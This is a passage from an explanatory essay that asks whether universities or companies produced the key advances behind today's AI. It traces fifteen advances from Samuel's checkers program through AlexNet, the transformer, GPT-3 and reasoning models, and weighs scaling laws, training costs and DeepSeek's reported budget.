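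These companies set out to build AGI, and their chatbots were a by-product of the attempt, which is the reverse of the order in the by-product view. The improved Siri also fits this pattern. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of Siri, so the voice assistant got its intelligence from a general model instead of developing into one.

Narrow commercial work still deserves some credit, because the network design behind today's language models came out of research on machine translation. OpenAI was aiming at general AI but did not know at first how to get there. Its early work ranged from tools for game-playing programs to robotics, and it only later decided that language models were the most promising path. But it was free to change direction, while a game studio whose programmers reached the same conclusion would still have had to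 finish its game.

Once OpenAI had something to sell, its business began to look like the one Moravec had wanted for robots, in which customers pay for each improvement and so finance the next. This worked better for language models because customers can use an unreliable one. A programmer who asks for ten pieces of code and gets eight good ones can throw away the other two, whereas a household robot has no such margin for error. OpenAI could therefore sell versions that were a long way from general intelligence. Each new model was also useful in many trades, so the company did not have to find a new market for every improvement, as a robot maker does.

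OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026).

A company that takes in $1.7 billion in its latest month can multiply that by twelve and report annualised revenue of over $20 billion, even if it took in much less over the previous twelve months. Its revenue may also be less than its costs. OpenAI changed its structure in 2025 so that it could raise more from investors, which it would hardly have needed to do if sales had covered its costs. Customers were paying for part of the work on new models, and investors were paying for the rest in the hope of much larger sales.

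### Leaving to do research

A company that depends on income from its products may stop doing the research that made them possible. It assigns its best people to features that customers ask for, and uses its chips to answer customers' questions instead of testing new ideas. Parent companies have often given up on their laboratories' work, as Sony and Honda did with humanoid robots.

Hassabis has described the competition as "ferocious". In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, partly because even Google did not have enough computing power for two separate frontier projects. He now calls Google DeepMind the "engine room" that supplies the rest of Google. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* quotes him as saying the laboratory had to "be scrappier, be faster, ship things really quickly."

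Several well-known researchers have left such companies to get away from this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the two students who built AlexNet with Hinton, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe system far more capable than people. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was returning to an "age of research", because making models larger would no longer be enough. He also argued that his company, which had raised about $3 billion, was less outmatched than it seemed, because larger companies had to use much of their computing power to serve customers and much of their researchers' time to work on product features.

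Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He said that many uses of this research lay outside Meta's business, so an independent company could do more with it. Jerry Tworek, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do there, and then started his own company.

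These people know the companies from the inside, and there are so many of them that they are hard to dismiss. But they were also raising money, and a founder with no product has an incentive to tell investors that the companies with products are distracted. In Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent* (2026), Hassabis, who has an obvious interest too, answered a question about a string of departures by saying that Google still had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any laboratory.

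Google DeepMind's record shows that a company with products can still do fundamental research. Its program AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem that biologists had worked on for 50 years. The company predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins and released them for free, and Hassabis received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. But most of this happened before ChatGPT, when Google was under less pressure to turn its research into products, so it is weaker evidence about what such a company would do in 2026.

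Selling products can also teach researchers things they would not learn in a laboratory. OpenAI says it learned from its first product how different safety problems were in the real world. Sutskever told Patel that he might release something earlier than planned, partly because reaching his goal could take longer than expected and partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025, and by October it was selling a service that helps researchers train language models.

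The research-first companies have not yet shown that they can do better. In autumn 2026 the leading general models came from companies that sell them widely, though most of the research-first companies were less than two years old. DeepSeek is the best evidence that putting research first can work, since it produced competitive models while largely ignoring applications. But it had a hedge fund's profits and 10,000 chips before it started. A newcomer that relies on investors may have to start selling once those investors want revenue, as OpenAI did in 2020.

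## Where the decisive advances were made

The leading general models of 2026 come from companies, but many of the methods they use are older than any general-AI company. Papers usually list each author's affiliation, so most of these methods can be traced to a university or a company.

The table below divides each of fifteen advances into three stages. The idea is the first clear description of a method. The first convincing demonstration is the result that persuaded other specialists that the method worked. Scaling up means using it on a much bigger problem or with much more computing power.

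| Advance | Idea | First convincing demonstration | Scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a game by self-play (Samuel's checkers program) | IBM, 1950s | IBM, 1959 | DeepMind, AlphaZero, 2017 |
| Backpropagation | Helsinki, 1970; Harvard, 1974 | UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon, 1986 | AT&T Bell Laboratories, 1990s |
| Convolutional networks | NHK (Japanese broadcaster), 1980 | AT&T Bell Laboratories, 1989 | Toronto, AlexNet, 2012 |
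| Chess search on special chips (Deep Blue) | Bell Laboratories, Belle, about 1980 | Carnegie Mellon, Deep Thought, 1988 | IBM, Deep Blue, 1997 |
| Temporal-difference learning (TD-Gammon) | Massachusetts Amherst, 1984 | IBM, TD-Gammon, 1992 | DeepMind, DQN, 2015 |
| Mixture of experts | MIT and Toronto, 1991 | Google, 2017 | Google, 2021 |
| LSTM | TU Munich and IDSIA (Lugano), 1997 | TU Munich, Bern and IDSIA, 2009 | Google, 2015–16 |
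| Neural language models | Montréal, 2003 | Brno and Johns Hopkins, 2010 | Google, 2016 |
| Deep networks on graphics cards (AlexNet) | Stanford, 2009 | Toronto, AlexNet, 2012 | Microsoft, 2015 |
| Learning from human preferences | TU Darmstadt and Marburg, 2011 | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | OpenAI, 2022 |
| Attention | Montréal and Jacobs University Bremen, 2014 | The same, 2014 | Google, 2016 |
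| Diffusion models | Stanford and UC Berkeley, 2015 | UC Berkeley, 2020 | OpenAI, 2022 |
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | Google, 2017 | OpenAI, 2018–20 |
| One language model for many tasks (GPT-3) | OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI, GPT-4, 2023 |
| Reasoning models | Google, 2022 | OpenAI, o1, 2024 | OpenAI and DeepSeek, 2025 |

A long short-term memory (LSTM) network reads a sequence one item at a time and can retain information for many steps. A diffusion model learns to remove a little noise from a picture, so it can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A mixture of experts contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each word, which saves computation.

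To make a model learn from human preferences, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A separate network learns to score the answers so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that people will prefer A. The score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

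The oldest advance in the table is Arthur Samuel's checkers program. It scored a position by adding up weighted features of the board, and it adjusted the weights by playing against a copy of itself. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that after 8 or 10 hours the program could play better than the person who wrote it. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he admitted that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters. Many people thought the game was solved anyway, and researchers largely ignored it for over 25 years, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. DeepMind later used self-play on a far larger scale for chess and Go.

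Some entries were hard to place. Seppo Linnainmaa in Helsinki and Paul Werbos at Harvard had worked out forms of backpropagation by 1974, but most researchers learned of it from David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who rediscovered it and published it in 1986. Convolutional networks were harder to place. Kunihiko Fukushima designed an early one at NHK, a public broadcaster whose laboratory was more like a company's than a university's. Yann LeCun later trained such networks with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, the historian Hansen Hsu (2025) places this work in Toronto, where LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher, but LeCun's well-known 1989 paper on reading postal codes gives his address as AT&T Bell Laboratories.

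### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, began as the project of one student, Feng-hsiung Hsu, at Carnegie Mellon. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu dates its start to 1985.

A chess program searches through each move it could make, every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on up to some limit. It scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose capturing a pawn allows two replies, with scores of +3 and −9 for the program, while castling allows replies with scores of +1 and 0. The opponent would choose −9 after the capture and 0 after castling, so the program castles.

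Alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program skip most of the positions it would otherwise examine. If the program has already found that castling is worth 0, it can stop examining a capture as soon as it finds a reply that brings the capture's value down to −9, because one strong reply is enough to rule a move out. Feng-hsiung Hsu explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that a program that examines the best moves early can search about twice as deep in the same time as it could without pruning.

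Claude Shannon had outlined the basic design in 1949 while at Bell Laboratories. The company later built Belle, a machine with special circuits for chess. In the early 1980s, Belle became the first program to reach the strength of a national master. Hsu wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) trace their chip's move generator back to Belle.

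At Carnegie Mellon, Hsu, Murray Campbell, Thomas Anantharaman and others built Deep Thought, which examined about 700,000 positions a second. In 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Campbell told Scientific American that Deep Thought was a side project and that IBM approached the students. Three of them moved to IBM in 1989 and 1990.

IBM then supported the project for most of a decade. In February 1996 a version with 216 custom chips lost to Kasparov by 4 games to 2. Kasparov had found its weaknesses after four games and won the last two easily. For the rematch, Hsu redesigned the chip and the team more than doubled the number of chips to 480. They spent most of their remaining time working on how the machine scored positions, using over 8,000 features and advice from a grandmaster. Deep Blue won the rematch by 3.5 to 2.5. In its longer searches it averaged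 126 million positions a second, about 180 times as many as Deep Thought.

Students had reached grandmaster level as a side project, but beating the world champion took hundreds of custom chips and years of full-time work, which a company could more easily fund. The students had started from a company's design, so companies contributed to inventing chess machines as well as scaling them up. Deep Blue contributed little to strong AI. It could only play chess, and the language models of 2026 are not based on it.

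### AlexNet

AlexNet did far more for general AI. In 2012 it showed that a large neural network could recognise objects in photographs much better than any rival method. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built it with Hinton while they were students at Toronto.

They needed many labelled pictures, and these came from another university. Fei-Fei Li began the ImageNet collection in 2006, aiming to cover every noun in English, and finished it in 2009 as a professor at Stanford. Her group gathered pictures from the internet and hired people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. According to Hansen Hsu, the collection was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier one. Li started an annual contest in 2010, but for two years the best programs improved only slightly.

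AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture. Each filter responds to a pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs, and later layers combine these patterns into more complicated ones, such as fur or wheels. AlexNet's first filters covered 11 by 11 dots in three colours, so each needed only 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. In an ordinary network, each unit in the first layer has a weight for every number in the picture, so a colour picture of 224 by 224 dots would require 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 weights per unit.

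The network had about 60 million weights in eight layers. Krizhevsky trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, using two Nvidia gaming cards in a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so he split the network between them. One training run took five or six days, but he spent a year adjusting and retraining the network. To stop it from memorising the photographs, he switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, a method from Hinton's group called dropout.

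In the 2012 contest, each program could make five guesses about a photograph, and it made an error if none was right. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 percent. The Toronto group got its result by averaging the predictions of several networks, but even one network alone had an error rate of about 18 percent.

In 2011, before AlexNet, Dan Cireșan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland won four image-recognition contests with DanNet, which, like AlexNet, was a convolutional network trained on graphics cards. Those contests used smaller collections of pictures, and DanNet's wins did not change many minds. The share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks rose from hardly any before AlexNet to almost all afterwards.

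Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company in 2012, and Google bought it in March 2013 for an undisclosed price (University of Toronto, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, 2013). Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved from the university to Google, while Hinton divided his time between the two. Google had already given Hinton's research group $600,000. It also came to own AlexNet's source code, and the Computer History Museum negotiated with the company for five years before it could publish the code in 2025.

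### The transformer

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from Google. It built on attention, a method that a university group had developed for translation.

Earlier translation networks read a sentence word by word, encoded its meaning in one fixed-length list of numbers, and wrote the translation from that list. They did badly on long sentences because the list had to hold more meaning without getting any longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described a network that kept a separate list for every word. Before writing each word of the translation, the network calculated which words in the original mattered most and gave their lists the most weight.

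Attention raised the network's BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75 when it was trained on sentences of up to 50 words. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches one by a human. A conventional translation program still scored higher, at 33.30. The network with attention overtook it only after longer training, and only on sentences whose words were all in the network's vocabulary.

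This network still had to finish processing each word before starting the next, which wasted a graphics card's ability to work in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the word-by-word processing and kept the attention mechanism.

In a transformer, each word gets three lists of numbers. Its query describes what information would be useful for interpreting it, its key describes what kind of information it can supply, and its value contains that information. The network compares one word's query with every word's key:

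score = (query · key) / √d

The dot means that it multiplies matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The length of the lists is d, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from getting so large that training slows down. The network then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of a word = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all words

For the word "its" in "the bank raised its rates", suppose "bank" scores 2, "raised" 1 and "rates" 0, ignoring the other words. Their shares are then 67, 24 and 9 percent. The network adds up the three words' values in these proportions, so what it stores for "its" now depends mostly on "bank". It does this for all words in parallel, eight times in each layer with different weights, so that it can capture several kinds of relation between words.

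The larger version scored 28.4 translating English to German, more than 2 points better than any earlier system. It scored 41.8 translating English to French. The best earlier French result in the comparison was 41.29, from a group of networks that used about fifty times as much computation.

Training the Transformer took three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. Many university groups could have afforded that, so access to enormous computers does not explain why Google developed it first. However, the published training time excludes failed attempts, and Vaswani and colleagues say that one of them alone tested "countless model variants". Google also ran a very widely used translation service, which gave it a practical reason to want faster training.

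"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors. They all did the work at Google, although Aidan Gomez gave the University of Toronto as his address. By their account, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing networks that process text one word at a time with self-attention, which compares the words in a text with each other. Other researchers had already used self-attention for tasks such as reading comprehension, but usually together with the older networks. The transformer was therefore a corporate invention that depended heavily on academic work.

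### GPT-3

In 2018, OpenAI began using transformers to predict the next word, at first on a modest scale. Its second model, GPT-2, could attempt several tasks without separate training for each, but usually did much worse than specialised programs. OpenAI suspected that the model was too small. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

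GPT-3's design was almost the same as GPT-2's. The new result was how well the model could pick up a task from a few examples in its input. If someone types "sea, mer; dog, chien; house," the most likely next word is "maison", so the model translates without specific training in translation. Its weights don't change while it does this. OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes, and the larger ones generally gained more from the examples.

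One test involves predicting the last word of a passage, where the word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. GPT-3 got 86.4 percent right after seeing some examples, compared with 68.0 percent for the best earlier system. On a set of trivia questions it scored 71.2 percent, better than a system that had specialised training and could look things up. On questions that people had typed into Google, it scored 29.9 percent, compared with 44.5 percent for that system. It also did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

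GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and token, so the total was about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

That is nearly 14,000 times as many as the larger translation model of 2017 needed. Google's eight-chip machine would have taken about 130 years. OpenAI used a cluster of Nvidia chips that Microsoft provided. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in the training text, but they could not afford to train the model again. They estimated that the leftover questions had little effect on most of the results.

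The paper has 31 authors, compared with three for AlexNet and eight for the transformer. All worked at OpenAI, and one, Jared Kaplan, also belonged to Johns Hopkins University. Another was Sutskever, who had built AlexNet in Toronto eight years earlier. In this case a general-AI company supplied both the method and the scale, though the idea of the neural language model came from Montréal and the transformer from Google.

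### Counting the advances

Universities have the most ideas to their credit and almost none of the scaling up:

| Stage | University | Corporate research laboratory | General-AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| First convincing demonstration | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Scaling up | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Universities therefore lead by nine to six if we credit each advance to wherever people had the idea. Universities and companies are almost level if we credit whoever turned the idea into a working method, and companies lead by fourteen to one if we credit whoever scaled it up.

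Companies also made most of the hardware, with a few exceptions such as the chip Hsu designed as a student. The games industry contributed through its graphics cards, but no games studio or robot maker appears in the list of fifteen advances.

Funding is harder to trace, since universities, governments and companies often paid for different parts of the same work. Governments supported much of the university research, as the Air Force did for temporal-difference learning, while companies paid for nearly all of the scaling up. It is easier to identify who built the first full system. If any frontier model of 2026 counts as strong AI, a company built it. Otherwise, strong AI has not been built yet.

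These counts depend on which advances are included. Leaving out Samuel's program, Deep Blue and TD-Gammon because they only played board games gives universities an eight-to-four lead in ideas and a six-all tie in demonstrations. Adding ImageNet would raise the universities' count in every column. A single doubtful case can also change which side leads. If LeCun's work in Toronto counts as the first convincing demonstration of convolutional networks, universities lead in demonstrations by eight to seven instead of trailing by one. No reasonable change of this kind would come close to reversing the result for scaling up.

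Affiliations can also mislead. Some people work for a university and a company at the same time, as Hinton did after 2013. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, one of his former students, directed AI research at Apple while he was an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to the University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation*. Gomez's paper gives a university address for work done at a company.

Companies also hire people whom universities trained. Counting GPT-3 as entirely OpenAI's gives Toronto no credit for what Sutskever learned there. But giving universities credit for everything their graduates do would make the question pointless, because nearly every AI researcher went to one. It seems fairer to credit each advance to the place where people did the work and to treat training as a separate contribution, which universities made to almost all of the fifteen advances.

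### Do universities invent and companies scale up?

Nine of the fifteen advances, including backpropagation, LSTM, attention and diffusion models, fit the common summary that universities invent and companies scale up. The other six began in companies.

The transformer is the most important exception, since nearly all leading language models use it or a close relative. Samuel's program is another, because IBM produced both the idea and the demonstration when university AI had barely begun. Both cases are consistent with Nelson and Arrow's argument, since companies can do too little basic research overall while a few rich ones do some of it very well.

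There are also exceptions in which universities scaled up methods that companies had shown to work. AlexNet was a larger version of the networks that LeCun had developed at AT&T. It had a thousand times as many weights as his best-known digit reader, from 1998, which had about 60,000. Carnegie Mellon's students built a faster version of a Bell Laboratories chess machine, and IBM later built a faster version of theirs. ImageNet was also a university feat of scale, though in the size of a dataset rather than a network.

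Cost explains the exceptions better than any general difference in inventiveness. In 2012 the next advance in image recognition needed two gaming cards, which had sold for around $500 each, and a student could do the work in his bedroom. In 2020 the next advance in language models needed a cluster that few universities could have paid for. Universities scaled up their methods when they could afford to. The usual summary therefore fairly describes the years after about 2015, but it wrongly implies that the division of labour is permanent, when it arose because advances became more expensive.

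Companies also seem to be doing more of the inventing than before. Of the fifteen ideas, the three that date from after 2015 all came from companies. Three cases are too few to prove much, and they are biased towards companies because it can take decades to recognise a good idea. Someone making a similar list in 1995 would probably have left out mixture of experts, which MIT and Toronto researchers had proposed in 1991 and Google demonstrated on a large scale in 2017.

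### Since 2024

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, are the main new advance of 2024 to 2026. The idea came from work on how to phrase questions. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an online textbook that has been updated since, credits Wei and colleagues at Google with showing in 2022 that language models solve more problems if they first see examples with worked steps. Kojima and colleagues, led from the University of Tokyo, found that adding "Let's think step by step" also helped.

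OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, went further, because the company had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. OpenAI did not publish the details. DeepSeek did publish its own method, which has the model answer the same question several times and checks each answer:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one answer out of four is right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps that led to the right answer more likely and the others less likely. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that a model trained this way had improved from about 16 percent to over 70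 percent on a difficult mathematics competition.

The paper that introduced DeepSeek's method lists affiliations with the company, Tsinghua University and Peking University, and its first author was a Tsinghua student interning at DeepSeek. In 2022, Stanford researchers working with Google trained a model on its own successful reasoning. Universities therefore contributed to reasoning models, but companies gave the first convincing demonstrations and scaled up the methods.

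Gated DeltaNet fits the older pattern better, although Nvidia was involved from the start. It began with an MIT student, and Alibaba later used it in a much larger model.

Counts of finished models understate universities' contribution, because a model that a company builds with a university's idea is credited only to the company. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, industry produced 87, academia one, the two together five, and other organisations two, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Since 2014 Google has produced 191 notable models, while Tsinghua and Stanford, the leading universities by this count, have produced 26 each.

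The origins of ideas are also getting harder to trace. Stanford HAI found that the developers of 80 of those 95 models did not release the training code. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's layers and training data in detail. OpenAI has published no comparable account of o1, so outsiders cannot say how much of its method came from university research.

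## How far money and computing power decide

Companies do nearly all the scaling up of AI because universities can no longer afford it. Good ideas can sometimes make up for having less computing power, but for most of the field's history computing power has mattered more than researchers wanted to believe.

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that simpler programs that search or learn on a larger scale eventually overtake programs built on human knowledge of the task. He wrote that researchers usually plan as though their computers will never get faster, which leaves adding such knowledge as the only way to improve a program. This works at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but a few years later computers are much faster and the simpler programs do better. In chess, many researchers had tried to imitate human understanding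 and were dismayed when Deep Blue won mainly by searching. The same happened in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition when statistical methods beat those based on knowledge of words and sounds.

These cases are less clear-cut than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue's team put a lot of chess knowledge into its 8,000 features, and convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. Still, few methods that rely mainly on human knowledge have kept their lead as computers became thousands of times faster.

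His explanation is the falling price of computing power, which ought to help universities as much as anyone. But Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. AI chips have become only about 30 percent more cost-effective a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If nothing else changed, spending on each training run would have had to grow by

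5 / 1.3 ≈ 3.8 times a year

After five years, a laboratory with a fixed budget could buy about 3.7 times as much computing power, while frontier runs would be about 3,000 times as large. Longer runs and better use of chips account for some of the difference, but bigger budgets probably account for most of it. In 2026, demand from AI companies helped push up the cost of renting chips by about 30 percent, so a fixed grant now buys nearly a quarter fewer hours.

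### Scaling laws

Investors are more willing to pay for a larger computer if somebody can tell them roughly what they will get. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, offered a way to do this. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is high when the model is bad at predicting text. If the model gave the correct next word a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p, and the loss on a text is the average over all its words. When the model was the right size and had enough text to learn from, they found that

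loss = (constant / training compute)^0.05

Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the correct word a probability of 13.5 percent. With ten times the computing power, its loss falls to 1.78 and that probability rises to about 17 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power.

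These returns diminished steeply but steadily, and some of the trends held over a more than ten-millionfold range. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network mattered little. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold barely affected the loss. A company could therefore make some progress by spending more, without waiting for a new idea.

The formula is not a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local description of experiments, because different set-ups give different slopes. One of its first predictions also turned out to be expensively wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a company with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*,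 found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict every word. The second term is large if the model is too small, and the third is large if it was trained on too little text. Kaplan's group had used the same training schedule regardless of the amount of text, so short runs gave worse results than they could have.

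Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, used about the same training compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The improvement came from an idea rather than a bigger budget, but finding and confirming that idea took hundreds of training runs and one very large one. The team worked at DeepMind, and few universities could have paid for the experiments.

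When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the corrected formula to small runs and used it to predict larger ones, the predictions got worse as the gap in training compute widened. A lower loss also does not show which jobs a model will be able to do. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025. The data analyst Josh You believes that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. The scaling laws gave investors good reason to expect better predictors of text, but did not show that enough money would produce strong AI.

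### The price of a frontier model

Epoch AI gives Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A leading AI chip of that time could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it sustains 4 × 10¹⁴, the run takes

5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 350 million chip-hours

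At $2 per chip-hour, a computation that takes 350 million chip-hours costs about $700 million. A company with 200,000 chips would finish it in ten weeks, while a university group with eight of the same chips would need about 5,000 years.

Epoch AI's own estimate is lower, at 246 million chip-hours and $490 million, because it implies that the chips worked faster. It relies partly on vague statements by xAI, so either figure could be far from correct. Even at the lower estimate, the university group would need thousands of years.

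Final training runs are also only a small part of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024, with 9.6 percent going to the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of the total at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public.

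Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading laboratories were using at the end of 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the chip in the example above.

| Laboratory | Best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
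| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. All companies' combined capital spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world economic output. The five laboratories probably use less than half of the resulting computing power. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, cloud customers and programs that choose what people see on social media.

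Among companies this rich, more computing power does not reliably produce a better model. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI judged in May that Google DeepMind was behind Anthropic and OpenAI at programming by AI agents. A laboratory needs an enormous budget to compete, but its researchers and its choice of projects still affect whether it leads.

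### Who builds the large models

Companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. These figures are based on the ten largest models of each year, averaged over three years. Size here means the number of parameters, which is only a rough measure of computing power and ability. Chinchilla, for example, outperformed a model four times its size.

Companies also came to lead more often in test results, though the change was less dramatic. On 20 benchmarks for tasks such as translation and object recognition, companies had the leading model, alone or with a university, 62 percent of the time before 2017 and 91 percent of the time between 2020 and early 2023. In sentiment analysis (judging the emotional tone of a text), universities led 77 percent of the time until 2017, but after 2020 they never led on their own.

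In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models, and academia produced one on its own. Stanford HAI also credits Tsinghua University with a part in four of the 95, so universities were somewhat more involved than that one model suggests.

The count also depends on what "notable" means. Epoch AI, which keeps the list, includes a model if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best result on a recognised benchmark or great historical importance. A model can also qualify on cost alone. The threshold is $1 million or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is more, which would be about $5 million if that model is Grok 4. A company can therefore get a model onto the list by spending enough, even if nobody uses it or learns anything from it.

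Citations take years to accumulate, so some academic models from 2025 may be added to the list later. The list also excludes theories with no trained model. The count is good evidence that universities rarely build expensive or widely used systems any more. It is much weaker evidence of where the ideas in those systems came from, and almost no evidence of who does the most research.

### How cheap was DeepSeek?

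The best-known evidence against the importance of money is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 by DeepSeek, a hedge fund's AI company. The company reports in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 each. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and performed about as well or worse. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many, on better chips.

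The figure is plausible, though some people doubted it. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, so only a small part of its 671 billion parameters is active for each word. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) accounted for this and used the usual formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used its operations and chips more efficiently, but the scaling laws still applied.

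DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covers only the final training run. The company says it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries because it is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price. If DeepSeek divided its computing between research and final training in the same proportions as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would have been between $25 million and $58 million, but nobody outside the company knows the real proportion. DeepSeek also needed 2,048 chips in one place to finish the run in under two months, while the university group with eight chips would have needed 40 years.

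Followers can also save money because the leaders have already paid to find out what works and what doesn't. They learn from the leaders' papers and from rumours, and they can train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The two expected followers to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share of their money on final runs. MiniMax's spending fits this but Z.ai's does not, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, the low cost of copying a frontier model does not show that anyone could have built the original cheaply.

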